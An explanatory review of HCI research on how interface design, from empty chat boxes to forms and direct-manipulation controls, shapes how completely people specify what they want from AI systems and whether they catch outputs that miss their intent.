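# How interface design affects what people tell AI systems they want, and whether they notice when they get something else

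## What does it mean to specify intent to an AI, and what part does the interface play?

People tell AI systems what they want through an interface, which may be an empty chat box, a form with menus and sliders, a series of questions, or a proposed plan with a button to approve it. The interface also shows them what the system produced, and often how it did so. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) measure how interface design affects what people manage to say and whether they notice when the result isn't what they wanted.

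A user's *intent* is the set of conditions they want the result to meet, including any they haven't stated or even worked out. The *specification* is the part of the intent they have expressed to the system in any form. Some conditions are *constraints*, which the result must satisfy, and others are preferences among acceptable results. A request is *underspecified* when it leaves the system to decide details the user may care about. A *misaligned output* is a result that departs from the user's intent.

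*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment on showing users the options an agent did not choose, opens with a hypothetical case. A teacher planning a school trip asks an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser) what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and six adults. The teacher mentions the ages because children's tickets are probably cheaper. When the agent returns a price, the teacher reviews its steps, checks that the price matches the website and fits the budget, and tells the agent to buy the tickets. At the entrance the group owes a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children were residents of the state.

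The price was *task-valid*, meaning that it fit the words of the request, but not *user-valid*, because it did not fit what this user needed. This can happen even with a capable model and a careful teacher. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that an agent that found a task-valid answer every time could still fail in this way.

### From operations to outcomes

In conventional software, the user gets a result by choosing operations, such as deleting a word, opening a page or drawing a line. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with modern AI, where the user describes the outcome and the system works out the operations. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, already let people state what they want without saying how to fetch it, but a query must follow a strict grammar, unlike a request in ordinary English. Someone who types "Write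 me a TODO app" hasn't specified the programming language, the devices the app should run on or its features, and the system will produce an app anyway.

Choosing operations is tedious, but it makes users face decisions that they can miss when they delegate the task. If the teacher had bought the tickets by hand, the booking page would probably have listed resident and non-resident prices side by side, and the teacher would have had to pick one.

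The standard vocabulary for such problems comes from Donald Norman, who wrote *The Design of Everyday Things*. He described two gulfs that a user has to cross. The *gulf of execution* is the difficulty of working out what input will make the system do what the user wants. The *gulf of evaluation* is the difficulty of understanding what state the system is in, and so whether the goal is any closer. Crossing both gulfs involves seven stages: the user sets a goal, forms an intention, plans a sequence of actions, carries it out, perceives the system's response, interprets it and evaluates it against the goal.

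*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) argues that human-computer interaction (HCI) research has mostly taken for granted how people form intentions. The designer of a "bold" button doesn't need to know why a writer wants bold type. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, change this because they accept almost any request in ordinary language. In the paper's words, "intentions are the actions": users have no sequence of buttons to learn, but they still have to decide what they want and put it into a prompt, the text they send to the model.

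### The gulf of envisioning

Subramonyam and colleagues describe a difficulty that Norman's two gulfs do not quite cover. They call it the *gulf of envisioning*, the distance between a person's first, rough intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do and what it will produce. Their example is the request "Write a toast for Taylor". The output may be competent but useless to someone who needed a warm, five-minute toast for a best friend's retirement party, with a joke and a mention of golf. They divide the gulf into three gaps.

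The *capability gap* arises when a person doesn't know what the task should be in enough detail for a model to carry it out. Cutting a two-page text to one page involves many choices about what to keep. A writer makes these choices while writing, often without noticing, but someone who delegates the job has to make them beforehand. Even familiar tasks are hard to describe without doing them. For example, people asked to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich leave steps out.

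People face the *instruction gap* when they know what they intend but not how to word it. Better models can narrow this gap more directly than the others, and Terry and colleagues say that training early language models to follow instructions partly did so.

The *intentionality gap* is not knowing what to expect of the output. A person who writes the toast forms a standard for judging it while planning, drafting and revising. Someone who types a one-line prompt skips those steps and has to judge a finished text without that standard, so they may rely on the model's version. A better display can fix the gulf of evaluation, where the problem is unclear feedback from the system, but it will not help someone who has never considered what the toast should be about.

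Thinking harder before typing takes work, and a short prompt often produces something adequate. Subramonyam and colleagues treat writing the short prompt as a reasonable trade of effort against expected quality. But each revision takes time to read, and people tend to fixate on the first version they see and polish it when they should have asked for something different.

The theory implies that someone who has thought a request through should also judge the answer better. That is plausible, but the argument is based on cognitive research into writing and problem solving and on an analysis of existing interfaces, not on a test of whether people who specify more catch more errors.

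### Where an interface can act

Terry and colleagues start from a simpler cycle (the user gives input, the system acts, the user assesses the output) and attach an objective to each step. In all three, "alignment" means only agreement between one user and one system about one task.

*Specification alignment* is agreement on what to produce. The user describes an outcome, checks that the system has interpreted it correctly, and refines the interpretation until it is close enough. For the aquarium, the agent might restate the request as "50 resident children and six resident adults" before looking anything up. Specification alignment doesn't cover whether the agent can then find the right price.

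*Process alignment* is agreement on how to produce the output. The user might restrict the agent to the aquarium's website, watch the steps as they happen, or stop the work partway. *Evaluation alignment* concerns the finished result. At a minimum, the interface should help the user check that the output meets their objective. A more demanding aim is to help them understand the output, which matters when the system knows more about the subject than they do.

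Of the objectives, specification corresponds to Norman's gulf of execution, and assessing results corresponds to his gulf of evaluation. Process corresponds to both, because a record of the steps can help users steer the work and check it.

Most interfaces address the objectives roughly in order, before, during and after the work, but the user and the system can also agree on the specification late. A system may act on its best interpretation and report that interpretation along with the result, which saves time when the guess was right or the result is easy to edit. Terry and colleagues would have the user confirm first where an action is costly, unsafe or impossible to undo. In the aquarium task, looking up a price again takes almost no effort, so the agent had no need to interrupt the teacher at that point to ask about residency. The assumption did need to be confirmed before the agent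 bought 56 tickets. A line beside the price saying "assumes all visitors are state residents" would have been early enough, provided the teacher read it before approving the purchase.

One display can also serve several objectives. Michael Xieyang Liu and colleagues built a spreadsheet tool that turns a plain-language request into code, then translates the code back into plain-language steps that the user can edit and resubmit. The steps show how the system interpreted the request, let the user change the procedure, and explain the output.

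### Three kinds of missing detail

An interface that tried to settle every open detail would be unbearable to use, so designers have to choose which ones it should address. In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) offer a way to sort these details. They reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems from eleven HCI venues and coded, among other things, what each design assumes about the details a user leaves out.

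Some details are *underconstrained*, meaning the user would accept any reasonable choice. The system can fill these in and let the user change them, since asking would waste the user's time. Sonora, a program for building three-dimensional soundscapes by voice, chooses the volume and position of a new sound when the user has mentioned neither.

Other details are *underexpressed*, meaning the user has a specific answer in mind but has not conveyed it, so a default may contradict it. The system has to recover the answer, for instance by proposing an interpretation for the user to confirm or correct, asking a targeted question, or offering a short list, which works only if it contains the right answer. Sometimes the user knows the answer but cannot phrase it. A parent may know what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" without being able to list the criteria. In such cases, users of Gensors,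 a tool for describing conditions that sensors should watch for, can provide example images instead of a description.

A detail is *indeterminate* when the user cares about it but has not yet decided what they want. They would accept some alternatives and reject others, and they form their criteria as they do so. They cannot yet answer a direct question about the detail, so they need candidates to react to or an open-ended conversation. For example, ImaginationVellum, a canvas for early design work, generates images in response to the sketches a designer places on it, and the designer discovers the concept along the way.

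Similar controls can serve different purposes. A follow-up question may collect an answer the user already has or help them work one out, and wording that suits the first purpose will frustrate someone who is still deciding. Ram and colleagues found that most systems use a single mechanism and do not adapt it as the user's needs change. They also found that systems tend to generate something and ask the user to react, even when the user already knew what they wanted and could have said so.

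The teacher's request leaves open details of each kind. The number of ticket files is underconstrained, so the agent can pick one file or 56. A guided tour, if the aquarium sells one, is probably indeterminate, because the teacher may have no opinion until they see its price and length on the screen. Residency is best described as underexpressed, because the teacher knows where the children live, or can look it up, and only one answer gives the correct total. The agent treated residency as underconstrained and filled in a default.

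All of these details look alike to the agent, because the teacher mentioned none of them. This case is harder than one in which a user leaves out a preference they know they have, because the teacher had not thought about residency at all. But the price list showed different prices for the same child depending on address, which was evidence that residency mattered and that the teacher was the one who could settle it.

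Ram and colleagues coded the assumptions built into designs, because papers about systems don't show what users were thinking. Their finding that underconstrained and indeterminate gaps make up a large part of the collection therefore describes what designers expect of users, not how often real users are indifferent or undecided. The review covers open-ended creative work such as writing, coding and design, so applying its scheme to ticket buying extends it beyond the systems it came from.

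### Measuring what people say and what they notice

Nobody can observe a person's intent directly. Studies of how completely people specify it need a stand-in, and each stand-in misses something.

One way to identify what a request left out is to look at what the person eventually says. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature over many steps and writes a long report with citations. When a researcher reworded a query after seeing an answer, the study compared the first version with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final query contained information that the first lacked. Of those 176 first queries, 45% lacked the scope of the question (such as a period, place or population), 37% the precise terminology and 33% preferences about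 the answer. The comparison included only reworded queries, so these figures do not show how often requests in general leave something out. The method also cannot separate what the researchers already knew from what the first answer taught them, and it misses details that never came up, such as residency in the teacher's case.

Another approach starts with a complete request and takes information out. Wen and colleagues shortened or blurred existing research questions, gave both versions to the same agent, and graded both answers against the complete one. If *q* is the complete query, *q′* the reduced one, *a*(·) the agent's answer and *S* a score for how well an answer meets a query, the effect of the missing information is the average over all queries of

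*S*(*a*(*q′*); *q*) − *S*(*a*(*q*); *q*).

A negative value means that the omission made the answer worse for the person who wanted *q*. The *q* after each semicolon means that the answer is graded against *q*, because grading the answer to *q′* against *q′* would show only whether it was task-valid.

Experimenters can also give participants an intent. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) asked people to work with a model to reproduce a target image and to write a job-application message that followed a brief, including the addressee's name and the signature. The experimenter then knows what the result should be and can score it. This makes the task less realistic, because participants never have to work out what they want. The same participants also invented humorous acronyms, which had no fixed target, so their quality was a matter of judgment.

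In *A Framework for Designing Human-Computer Communication Interfaces*, Glassman proposes measuring how many rounds of expression and feedback it takes for a user to correctly and confidently conclude that the system has understood them. The user's intent may change during those rounds, sometimes as they express it, and only the user can say when the system has got it right.

Noticing is easier to measure, because an experimenter can plant the error. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions with explicit constraints, such as having a smart lock installed within a week, and prepared some answers that broke one of the constraints, for example with a two-week timeline. They recorded whether participants accepted the answer unchanged, whether a written request for changes named the violation, how long participants spent reviewing, and whether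 they later reported noticing the problem. These measures sometimes conflicted, as people who reported noticing the specific violation still left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time. Some of these reports may reflect hindsight, since the researchers asked after explaining the error, but a person can also notice a problem and accept it anyway.

Whether people notice an error also depends on its type. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken constraint and only one identified a statement that contradicted its source. A detection rate from one study is therefore weak evidence of how often people notice other types of error.

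Studies that plant errors also need to include correct answers, or a participant who distrusts everything will seem good at spotting errors. In *HANSEL* (2026), a study of how people verify the answers of web-browsing agents, participants judged answers to eight tasks, four correct and four wrong. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying an annual membership to a children's museum.

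When a question has several defensible answers, researchers can measure how far an output shifts people's answers toward its own. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues use the *Weight of Advice*, a person's final estimate minus their initial one, divided by the displayed value minus the initial one. Someone who starts at 10, sees 30 and ends at 25 has a weight of 0.75. Following good advice can also produce a high weight, so a high weight indicates *overreliance*, the acceptance of an output that the user should have rejected or corrected, only when the experimenter has chosen a misleading value to display.

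Satisfaction ratings are much easier to collect than any of these measures, but they don't show whether users specified their intent completely or noticed when the result differed from it. The teacher would have given the agent full marks until arriving at the aquarium. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, had three people rate 150 customer-service conversations between AI agents and simulated customers. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations rated satisfactory and 57.3% of the whole sample, so the ratings gave essentially no information about whether the task had succeeded. The raters were reading transcripts and had no stake in the outcome, which weakens the comparison with real users. In a separate set of mathematics tutoring conversations, however, 38.7% of those that people rated at least 8 out of 10 had ended in a wrong answer.

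People who do the work themselves show a similar pattern. In a study by Morabito and colleagues, 162 participants changed their opinion of a model according to whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it. The quality of their work with it did not predict the change. An older experiment by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, is directly relevant to whether people notice an AI's mistakes. Participants judged the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI, which explained its advice either by listing the ingredients it recognized or by showing similar meals. Most preferred the lists and trusted them more. When the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the similar meals.

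Ratings are also a poor measure of how completely people have told a system what they want. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before seeing a recommendation, so they had told the system more than the other half. Yet the two groups gave nearly the same score, 5.6 and 5.5 out of 7, when asked whether they had been able to communicate clearly what mattered to them. The group that answered questions was more satisfied, at 5.3 compared with 4.9, and accepted 52% of the system's faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group.

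## How much do people leave out when they type into an empty chat box?

Most people use AI systems through an empty text box. It accepts one word or ten pages, and nothing on the screen shows what a complete request would contain.

Counting what people leave out is difficult because a conversation log holds only what they typed. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index, for example, can measure how often users state a goal or a format, but not the conditions they never mentioned. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis of public chat logs that found minor and severe underspecification in equal proportions. Most other evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change the chat box, or remove details from a request and observe how the model responds.

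### Why a blank field invites a short request

A missing detail is harder to spot than an ambiguous one. "Book the Friday flight" is ambiguous if two Fridays are possible, and a careful reader can find both readings in the words. The teacher's question about aquarium tickets wasn't ambiguous, so its wording didn't reveal that anything was missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) draws this distinction and points out that users can rarely know what information the model lacks. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) attributes omissions partly to the *curse of knowledge*, in which people assume the model has the same context they do and so leave constraints unstated.

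Typing also takes effort, and the writer can't know in advance how much another sentence would help. Hiemstra, Hauff and Azzopardi (2017), in *Exploring the Query Halo Effect in Site Search*, summarize a theory that people write longer search queries only if the results improve or typing takes less effort. With a chatbot, an extra sentence often improves the result, but someone who leaves it out never sees the better version.

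An AI system's work may look finished even when the user left something out of the request. *AM-Bench* (2026) gave AI agents tasks with full instructions, then made the goal, context or constraints vague or removed them. Without a clear goal, the completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points, and some agents stopped to ask for what they needed. A user would notice that. Without clear constraints, completion fell by only 2.1 points, while compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0. When the constraints were missing altogether, agents completed slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but every completed run broke the rules that the user had not mentioned. The benchmark evidently uses constraints that agents can't guess, so the 73-point drop is not an estimate for everyday requests, but it does show that users can't take a completed task as evidence that their request was complete.

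The effect of these omissions on real users is harder to isolate. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* cites a medical study by Bean and colleagues (2026) in which accuracy fell from 94.9% to 34.5%, and attributes the fall to incompletely described symptoms. But the 94.9% is for models that read the whole case. The 34.5% is for members of the public who discussed the case with a model and then named a condition themselves, so some of the fall could come from people misreading or ignoring a correct suggestion.

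### Changing only the box or its label

Search engines had a similar problem in the 1990s, when most queries had three words or fewer. *Verbosity and Interface Design* (Franzén and Karlgren, 2000) describes a 1997 experiment that tested whether a larger search box would lengthen them. Nineteen linguistics students searched the web for information such as the national holidays in February. Nine of them typed into a box six lines tall, and ten into a field that showed 18 characters but accepted 200. Queries averaged 3.43 words in the large box and 2.81 in the small one, a difference that fell just short of significance at the usual 95% level. The researchers did not measure whether the longer queries returned better results.

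A larger experiment did not reproduce the effect. In *Rutgers' TREC 2001 Interactive Track Experience*, Belkin, Cool and colleagues had 34 people search with both a single-line box and a five-line box, and found no overall difference in query length. The single line showed 50 characters, so it may not have been short enough to discourage longer queries. Instructions had a much bigger effect. Participants told to write full sentences or questions averaged 7.76 words per query, compared with 3.02 for those told to list words or phrases. Some of the extra words were needed only for grammar, and the people who wrote sentences did not do significantly better at the task.

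The following year, the team changed the label on the box. *Rutgers Interactive Track at TREC 2002*, by Belkin, Cool and colleagues, reports that 16 people saw the word "query" above the box, while another 16 saw a request to describe their information problem, with the advice that "the more you say, the better the results are likely to be". The longer label more than doubled the average query, from 4.85 words to 10.90. Without the common words that the search engine ignored, the averages were 4.24 and 6.45, so almost two-thirds of the extra words made no difference to the search. The label may not explain the whole increase, because the experimenter also demonstrated the system by typing sentences for one group and keywords for the other.

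The two groups found correct answers equally often, but people with the longer label needed fewer queries per search (2.09 compared with 2.64). *Query length in interactive information retrieval* (2003), a conference paper, reports that the technique also made people more satisfied with their searches.

Survey designers have tested answer boxes on many more people. *Open-Ended Questions in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2009) reports experiments within three surveys of randomly chosen undergraduates, with 1,528, 1,054 and 1,369 respondents. Doubling the height of the box did not change the length of answers from students who replied early, but it added 3 to 7 words among those who replied late, who were probably less motivated. A sentence telling students that the box did not limit the length of their answer added 6 to 19 words.

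Smyth and colleagues also counted the separate themes in each answer, which is a closer measure of completeness than word count. In one comparison, the added sentence raised the average answer from early respondents from 28.5 words to 46.0, but the average number of themes rose only from 2.1 to 2.3, so students mostly said more about the same points. Asking for more can also lead people to skip the question. An introduction that stressed the question's importance lengthened answers by three to six words but raised the share of students who skipped the question by four to six percentage points. *The Influence of the Answer Box Size on Item Nonresponse* reports that students skipped large boxes more often than small ones.

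A subtler nudge lengthened queries in the laboratory but not in ordinary use. Agapie and colleagues surrounded a search box with a glow that turned from pink to blue as the query grew. Among 61 people, queries averaged 6.6 words with the glow and 4.2 without it, but only 4.5 when the researchers also told people that longer queries worked better. Hiemstra and colleagues then tested the glow for 50 days on a university's search page used by 3,506 people. In the first of two trials, queries averaged 2.16 words with the glow and 2.18 without it, and the second trial found no effect either. Many of these visitors wanted something like the library page and had nothing useful to add.

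These results only partly apply to AI. People often have real conditions to state when they ask a language model for something, and the model can use whole sentences that an older search engine would have partly discarded. The finding most likely to transfer is that telling people what to write, and that writing it will help, works better than giving them more room. But none of these experiments measured whether people stated the conditions that mattered to them, and the length of their text is a weak indicator of that. The teacher, for example, could have filled six lines with the date of the trip and the name of the school without thinking of residency.

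### What models do with requirements nobody states

An omission does no harm when the model supplies the right detail anyway. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how often this happens, using 60 plausible requirements for applications that explain code, give travel advice or write product descriptions. The researchers took requirements from existing prompts, a model's suggestions and an analysis of errors, and kept those that at least one of three human reviewers thought important. One requirement for the travel adviser was to warn about the weather.

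Each prompt in the main test stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements. The researchers rotated which ones they included, so that every requirement appeared in some prompts and not in others. Scripts and a language model checked whether the outputs met each requirement, including the ones the prompt left out. The model's results agreed with human checks 95.6% of the time.

In 41.1% of cases, models guessed an unstated requirement well enough to meet it in at least 98% of their outputs. On average, though, leaving a requirement out reduced the rate at which they met it by 22.6%, and in the worst case by 93.1%. They successfully guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of requirements that apply under certain conditions, like the weather warning. Residency is also conditional, since it matters only at places that charge by address.

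People who write prompts do not seem to know which details they can safely omit. Models met 65.2% of the requirements in developers' prompts without being told to, so developers often asked for things they would have received anyway.

Guesses were also less stable than responses to explicit instructions. Yang and colleagues say that underspecified prompts are twice as likely to regress when the model or the prompt changes, a summary that combines two measurements. When a new version of a model replaced an old one, performance dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share among stated ones. When the rest of the prompt changed, performance varied more than twice as much on unstated requirements as on stated ones. One minor update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim, and someone who had learned that they didn't need to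 ask for skimmable text would have had no warning.

Stating every requirement would avoid these omissions, but models followed requirements less reliably when a prompt contained many. They followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o, so a typical output missed almost three of them. For the smaller Llama-3.3-70B, it fell to 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but models also neglected many that were compatible with the rest. Yang and colleagues then used an automated search to choose which requirements to state. The search dropped about half of them and improved the smaller model's average performance by 3.8%.

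The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The study also has no human users and covers only prompts that developers write once and run many times. Yang and colleagues consider underspecification less serious for ordinary users, who need only one satisfactory response to a request. That is true only for users who can tell whether a response is satisfactory, unlike the teacher.

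### Adding details as the conversation goes on

A short first request would matter less if the user could add the missing details later. Laban and colleagues tested this by cutting complete instructions into pieces, which they call *shards*, and giving them to a model one message at a time. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. A model that answers with only the rate and the target will get three hours, but the correct answer is five because some snowballs melt.

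A second model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and chose which piece to reveal next, partly based on any questions from the first model. The researchers tested 15 models on 600 instructions from six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. They ran every instruction ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

Models performed 39% worse on average when the instructions arrived in pieces. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message scored 95.1% as well as they did with the original instruction, so the rewording did not cause the drop. Laban and colleagues also measured *aptitude*, a model's 90th-percentile score over repeated runs of one instruction, and *unreliability*, the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same instruction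 differed by about 50 points out of 100.

The transcripts suggest that this happened because models proposed full answers too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on those answers even when new information contradicted them. Splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the problem in the two models tested this way. Repeating earlier information helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when it received the pieces one by one, 65.3 when each message repeated everything said so far, and 76.6 when a final message restated the whole request, compared with 93.0 when it had the full instruction from the start.

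The simulated user always had a complete specification and was ready to reveal all of it. The experiment therefore measures the harm from stating details late, and details that people never state would add to that harm. Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse, since real users wander off the subject and may end the conversation without giving enough information.

Newer models still show a loss, but a smaller one. When Laban's team repeated its test in early 2026, the average drop was 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Later that year, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for GPT-4o.

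Those losses are not directly comparable with the earlier percentages, which are relative to each model's score on the full instruction. The test conditions also differed. Averaged over the six tasks, GPT-4o lost about 28 points out of 100 in the original experiment and 19 in the new one. It is fairer to compare models within the new experiment, where GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% less than GPT-4o. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) extended the test to users who reject an answer or revise their request, and found that frontier models still did worse than when they received the equivalent request in a single message.

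According to The Decoder, the researchers advise people to have the model summarize their requests when a conversation goes wrong, then paste the summary into a new chat. An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that this will not always help. They took finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had it write the final answer again. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers but made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong. Tasks that involved calling software tools improved most, while programming tasks got worse, presumably because the earlier replies contained code worth keeping.

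### The dispute over chat as the default

In 2023, the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen named the designers' complaint the *articulation barrier*, meaning that a chat box makes people put what they want into written prose, which many find hard. He suspected that about half the population of rich countries could not write well enough to get good results from the chatbots of the time. He based this on surveys of adult literacy, not on tests of people writing prompts.

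In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, a 2023 study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, ten people without expertise in AI wrote prompts to improve a chatbot that talked users through a recipe. They experimented haphazardly, drew general conclusions from a single success or failure, and instructed the model as they would instruct a person. These findings are now mostly of historical interest, because models of that period often failed to follow plain instructions. By the time Yang and colleagues ran their tests, a model given one clear requirement nearly always met it. Wording a request has become easier, but knowing what to ask for, which is part of the gulf of envisioning, is still difficult.

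Free text lets anyone who can write a message start at once, without learning menus or commands, and state conditions that a form's designer didn't foresee. Yang and colleagues note that no task has a fixed set of requirements, because priorities differ between developers and settings. They used 20 requirements for travel advice alone, and a form with a field for each would be tedious for most trips and still incomplete for some. Free text also suits people who don't yet know what they want, since they can work it out in conversation, although current models handle such conversations less well than a complete request.

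Nielsen's argument is strongest for people who know what they want but struggle to write it down. The omissions in these experiments are a different problem, which good writers have too. Even a teacher who wrote well would have asked the agent about ticket prices without mentioning residency. An empty box lets people state the conditions they have in mind but doesn't remind them of others. Nielsen expected future systems to combine written requests with conventional buttons and menus.

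## Do forms and on-screen controls make requests more complete?

A form lists details that users of an empty chat box have to remember to include. Someone who sees a field labelled "Home state" can recognize that it applies to them without having to recall that it matters. If they skip the field, it stays visibly blank, and the software can require them to fill it before they continue.

Both effects depend on the designer, who can only provide fields for details they know are important. *Prompt middleware* is software that turns buttons, menus and fields into prompts for a language model. *Prompt Middleware* (2023) presents the designer's role as an advantage, because experts can build their knowledge of what makes a good request into the interface for people who lack it.

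### The aquarium request on two forms

Suppose the teacher's AI agent starts with a form that has fields for the venue, the date, the children's ages, the number of adults, and how many visitors live in the state. The teacher may not know that the aquarium's prices depend on where visitors live, but can still check the school's records and enter the numbers. The agent then has the information it needs to find the right total.

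The design of the field also matters. A menu that offers only "resident" or "non-resident" gives the teacher no way to describe a mixed group. If the designer preselects "resident", the teacher sees no blank to fill in, and the agent's old assumption becomes the form's default.

If the form has no residency field, the teacher can fill in every box and the agent will receive a neater request that still omits residency. The teacher may even feel more confident than with a chat box, because a full form looks like a complete request. A final "Anything else?" field would not help much, because the teacher would still have to think of residency unaided.

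Adding many fields makes a form tedious, and Yang and colleagues found that models follow each requirement less reliably when a prompt contains many. Forms therefore suit tasks that recur often enough for someone to learn what goes wrong. The aquarium's staff know to include residency on their own booking page because they set the prices. The designer of a general-purpose assistant doesn't know that much about every aquarium, let alone every other task.

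### Forms compared with a free prompt

In *Rethinking the UI of GenUI*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals spend 20 minutes with each of two tools that generate mock-ups of an app's screens. Half the participants were product managers and half were user-experience designers, all from one large North American software company. Google's Stitch took a free prompt, while MindSpan, a research prototype, had four required fields: the context, the app's intended user, that user's goal, and the tasks the user would carry out to reach it. The two assignments were an app to help office workers manage stress and an app to help parents plan weekends with their children.

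Participants then rated each tool's input from 1 to 7 on four statements, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Both tools had a median of 5 for helping people articulate their requirements and for confidence that the tool had understood them. The form had a higher median for guiding people to aspects they might have missed (5 compared with 4), while the free prompt had a higher median for making it easy to provide the necessary details (5.5 compared with 4). A moderate difference can easily fail to reach significance in a study of 24 people. On the statement about missed aspects, 17 participants rated the form 5 or higher, compared with only 10 for the free prompt.

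In interviews, several participants said the fields made them think harder about the problem. One designer had not distinguished users' tasks from their goals until the form listed them separately. Screen recordings showed people rewriting their free prompts several times but filling in each field once, with few changes. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants had worked out their answers to the fields before typing.

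Participants spent an average of 5.9 minutes of an 18.1-minute session filling in the form, and some spent more than half of their session on it. Ten found it hard to start with the form, especially the "tasks" field, and 19 preferred to begin with a free prompt. One product manager did not want to think about such details before seeing a design. Many of these details were what Ram and colleagues call indeterminate, so the form required answers that participants didn't have yet. Other participants had ideas that didn't fit any of the fields.

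Participants often suggested a compromise in which people start in free text and the software sorts what they write into fields, then points out what is missing. The study did not test this.

The study also can't isolate the effect of the form, because the tools differed in other ways. MindSpan took users through a range of alternative designs before drawing any screens, and then drew only rough sketches, while Stitch went straight to one polished design. Participants felt the sketches didn't suit their needs well, and their disappointment may have affected what they said about the form. The researchers also didn't count the details in each request or judge the finished designs. The study is therefore good evidence of how professionals experience a form, but weak evidence of how much more detail they give when they use one.

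*Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2025) reports a classroom experiment that examined students' requests to ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned 58 students on a graduate robotics course in Switzerland to use either ordinary ChatGPT (32) or a form connected to it (26). Students with the form first chose whether they wanted to understand, implement or debug something, then filled in fields suited to that purpose. The software combined their answers into one prompt. After two programming sessions, the researchers removed the form, and everyone used ordinary ChatGPT for a third.

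The groups did not differ significantly in their programming scores or in what they learned. Teaching assistants coded 702 prompts from the second and third sessions. They counted "Here my bug" as unclear, for example, and a message explaining what the student had started and what help they needed as clear. Among requests to write code, the form group wrote a higher proportion of clear prompts while using the form (p = 0.036). The difference disappeared in the third session, and it could be a chance result because it was one of several comparisons.

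The measure closest to completeness was whether a prompt gave specific details, such as the line of code in question. Only about a fifth of prompts did, and the groups did not differ significantly. The form may have helped students phrase a request clearly, but there is no sign that it got them to include more.

Students did not come to prefer the form either. Of those who had tried it, 60% wanted to use ChatGPT alone in future and 12% wanted to use the form alone. In the second session, 46% of the form group sent three prompts or fewer, compared with 25% of the other group. Yet only two of the 40 reasons students gave for preferring ChatGPT were about having to fill in several sections. The most common reason, given 14 times, was that the form added nothing. One student who liked the form wrongly believed that its model had been trained on the course material.

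The habit didn't last, which matters more to a teacher than to an interface designer. A booking form that always has a residency field doesn't have to train people to mention residency elsewhere. But the fields in this experiment concerned the general structure of a question, and a generic field is less likely to remind someone of a specific fact they have overlooked.

### Controls on the result and controls made for the request

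Other controls let people change an existing result by pointing to something instead of describing it. HCI researchers call this *direct manipulation*. *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) added it to a chatbot that edits text, code and drawings. Users can select a word or a shape and type an instruction that applies only to that selection, or drag a shape into the prompt in place of a description. Each instruction then becomes a button they can apply to something else, and an undo button reverses mistakes.

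When a user selects a passage, the software asks the model to rewrite only that passage and inserts the result into the original. By selecting it, the user specifies both what to change and that everything else should stay the same. People often leave the second condition unstated, but here the software enforces it without relying on the model to comply.

Twelve people who had used ChatGPT and knew how to program each completed 24 editing tasks, half with DirectGPT and half with a replica of ChatGPT that ran the same model. The tasks included replacing five words with synonyms and adding a stem and leaves to a drawing of a flower.

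| Average per task | ChatGPT replica | DirectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 min 57 s | 56 s |
| Number of prompts | 3.67 | 1.90 |
| Words per prompt | 19.98 | 5.83 |
| Participant's rating of closeness to the target (out of 5) | 3.89 | 4.84 |

Participants also reached the three-minute limit on 35% of tasks with the replica and 8% with DirectGPT. Their selections replaced the words they would have needed to describe a location, so the shorter prompts expressed no less of what they wanted. Closeness improved for text and drawings but differed little for code, probably because a programmer can easily refer to "the first inner for loop".

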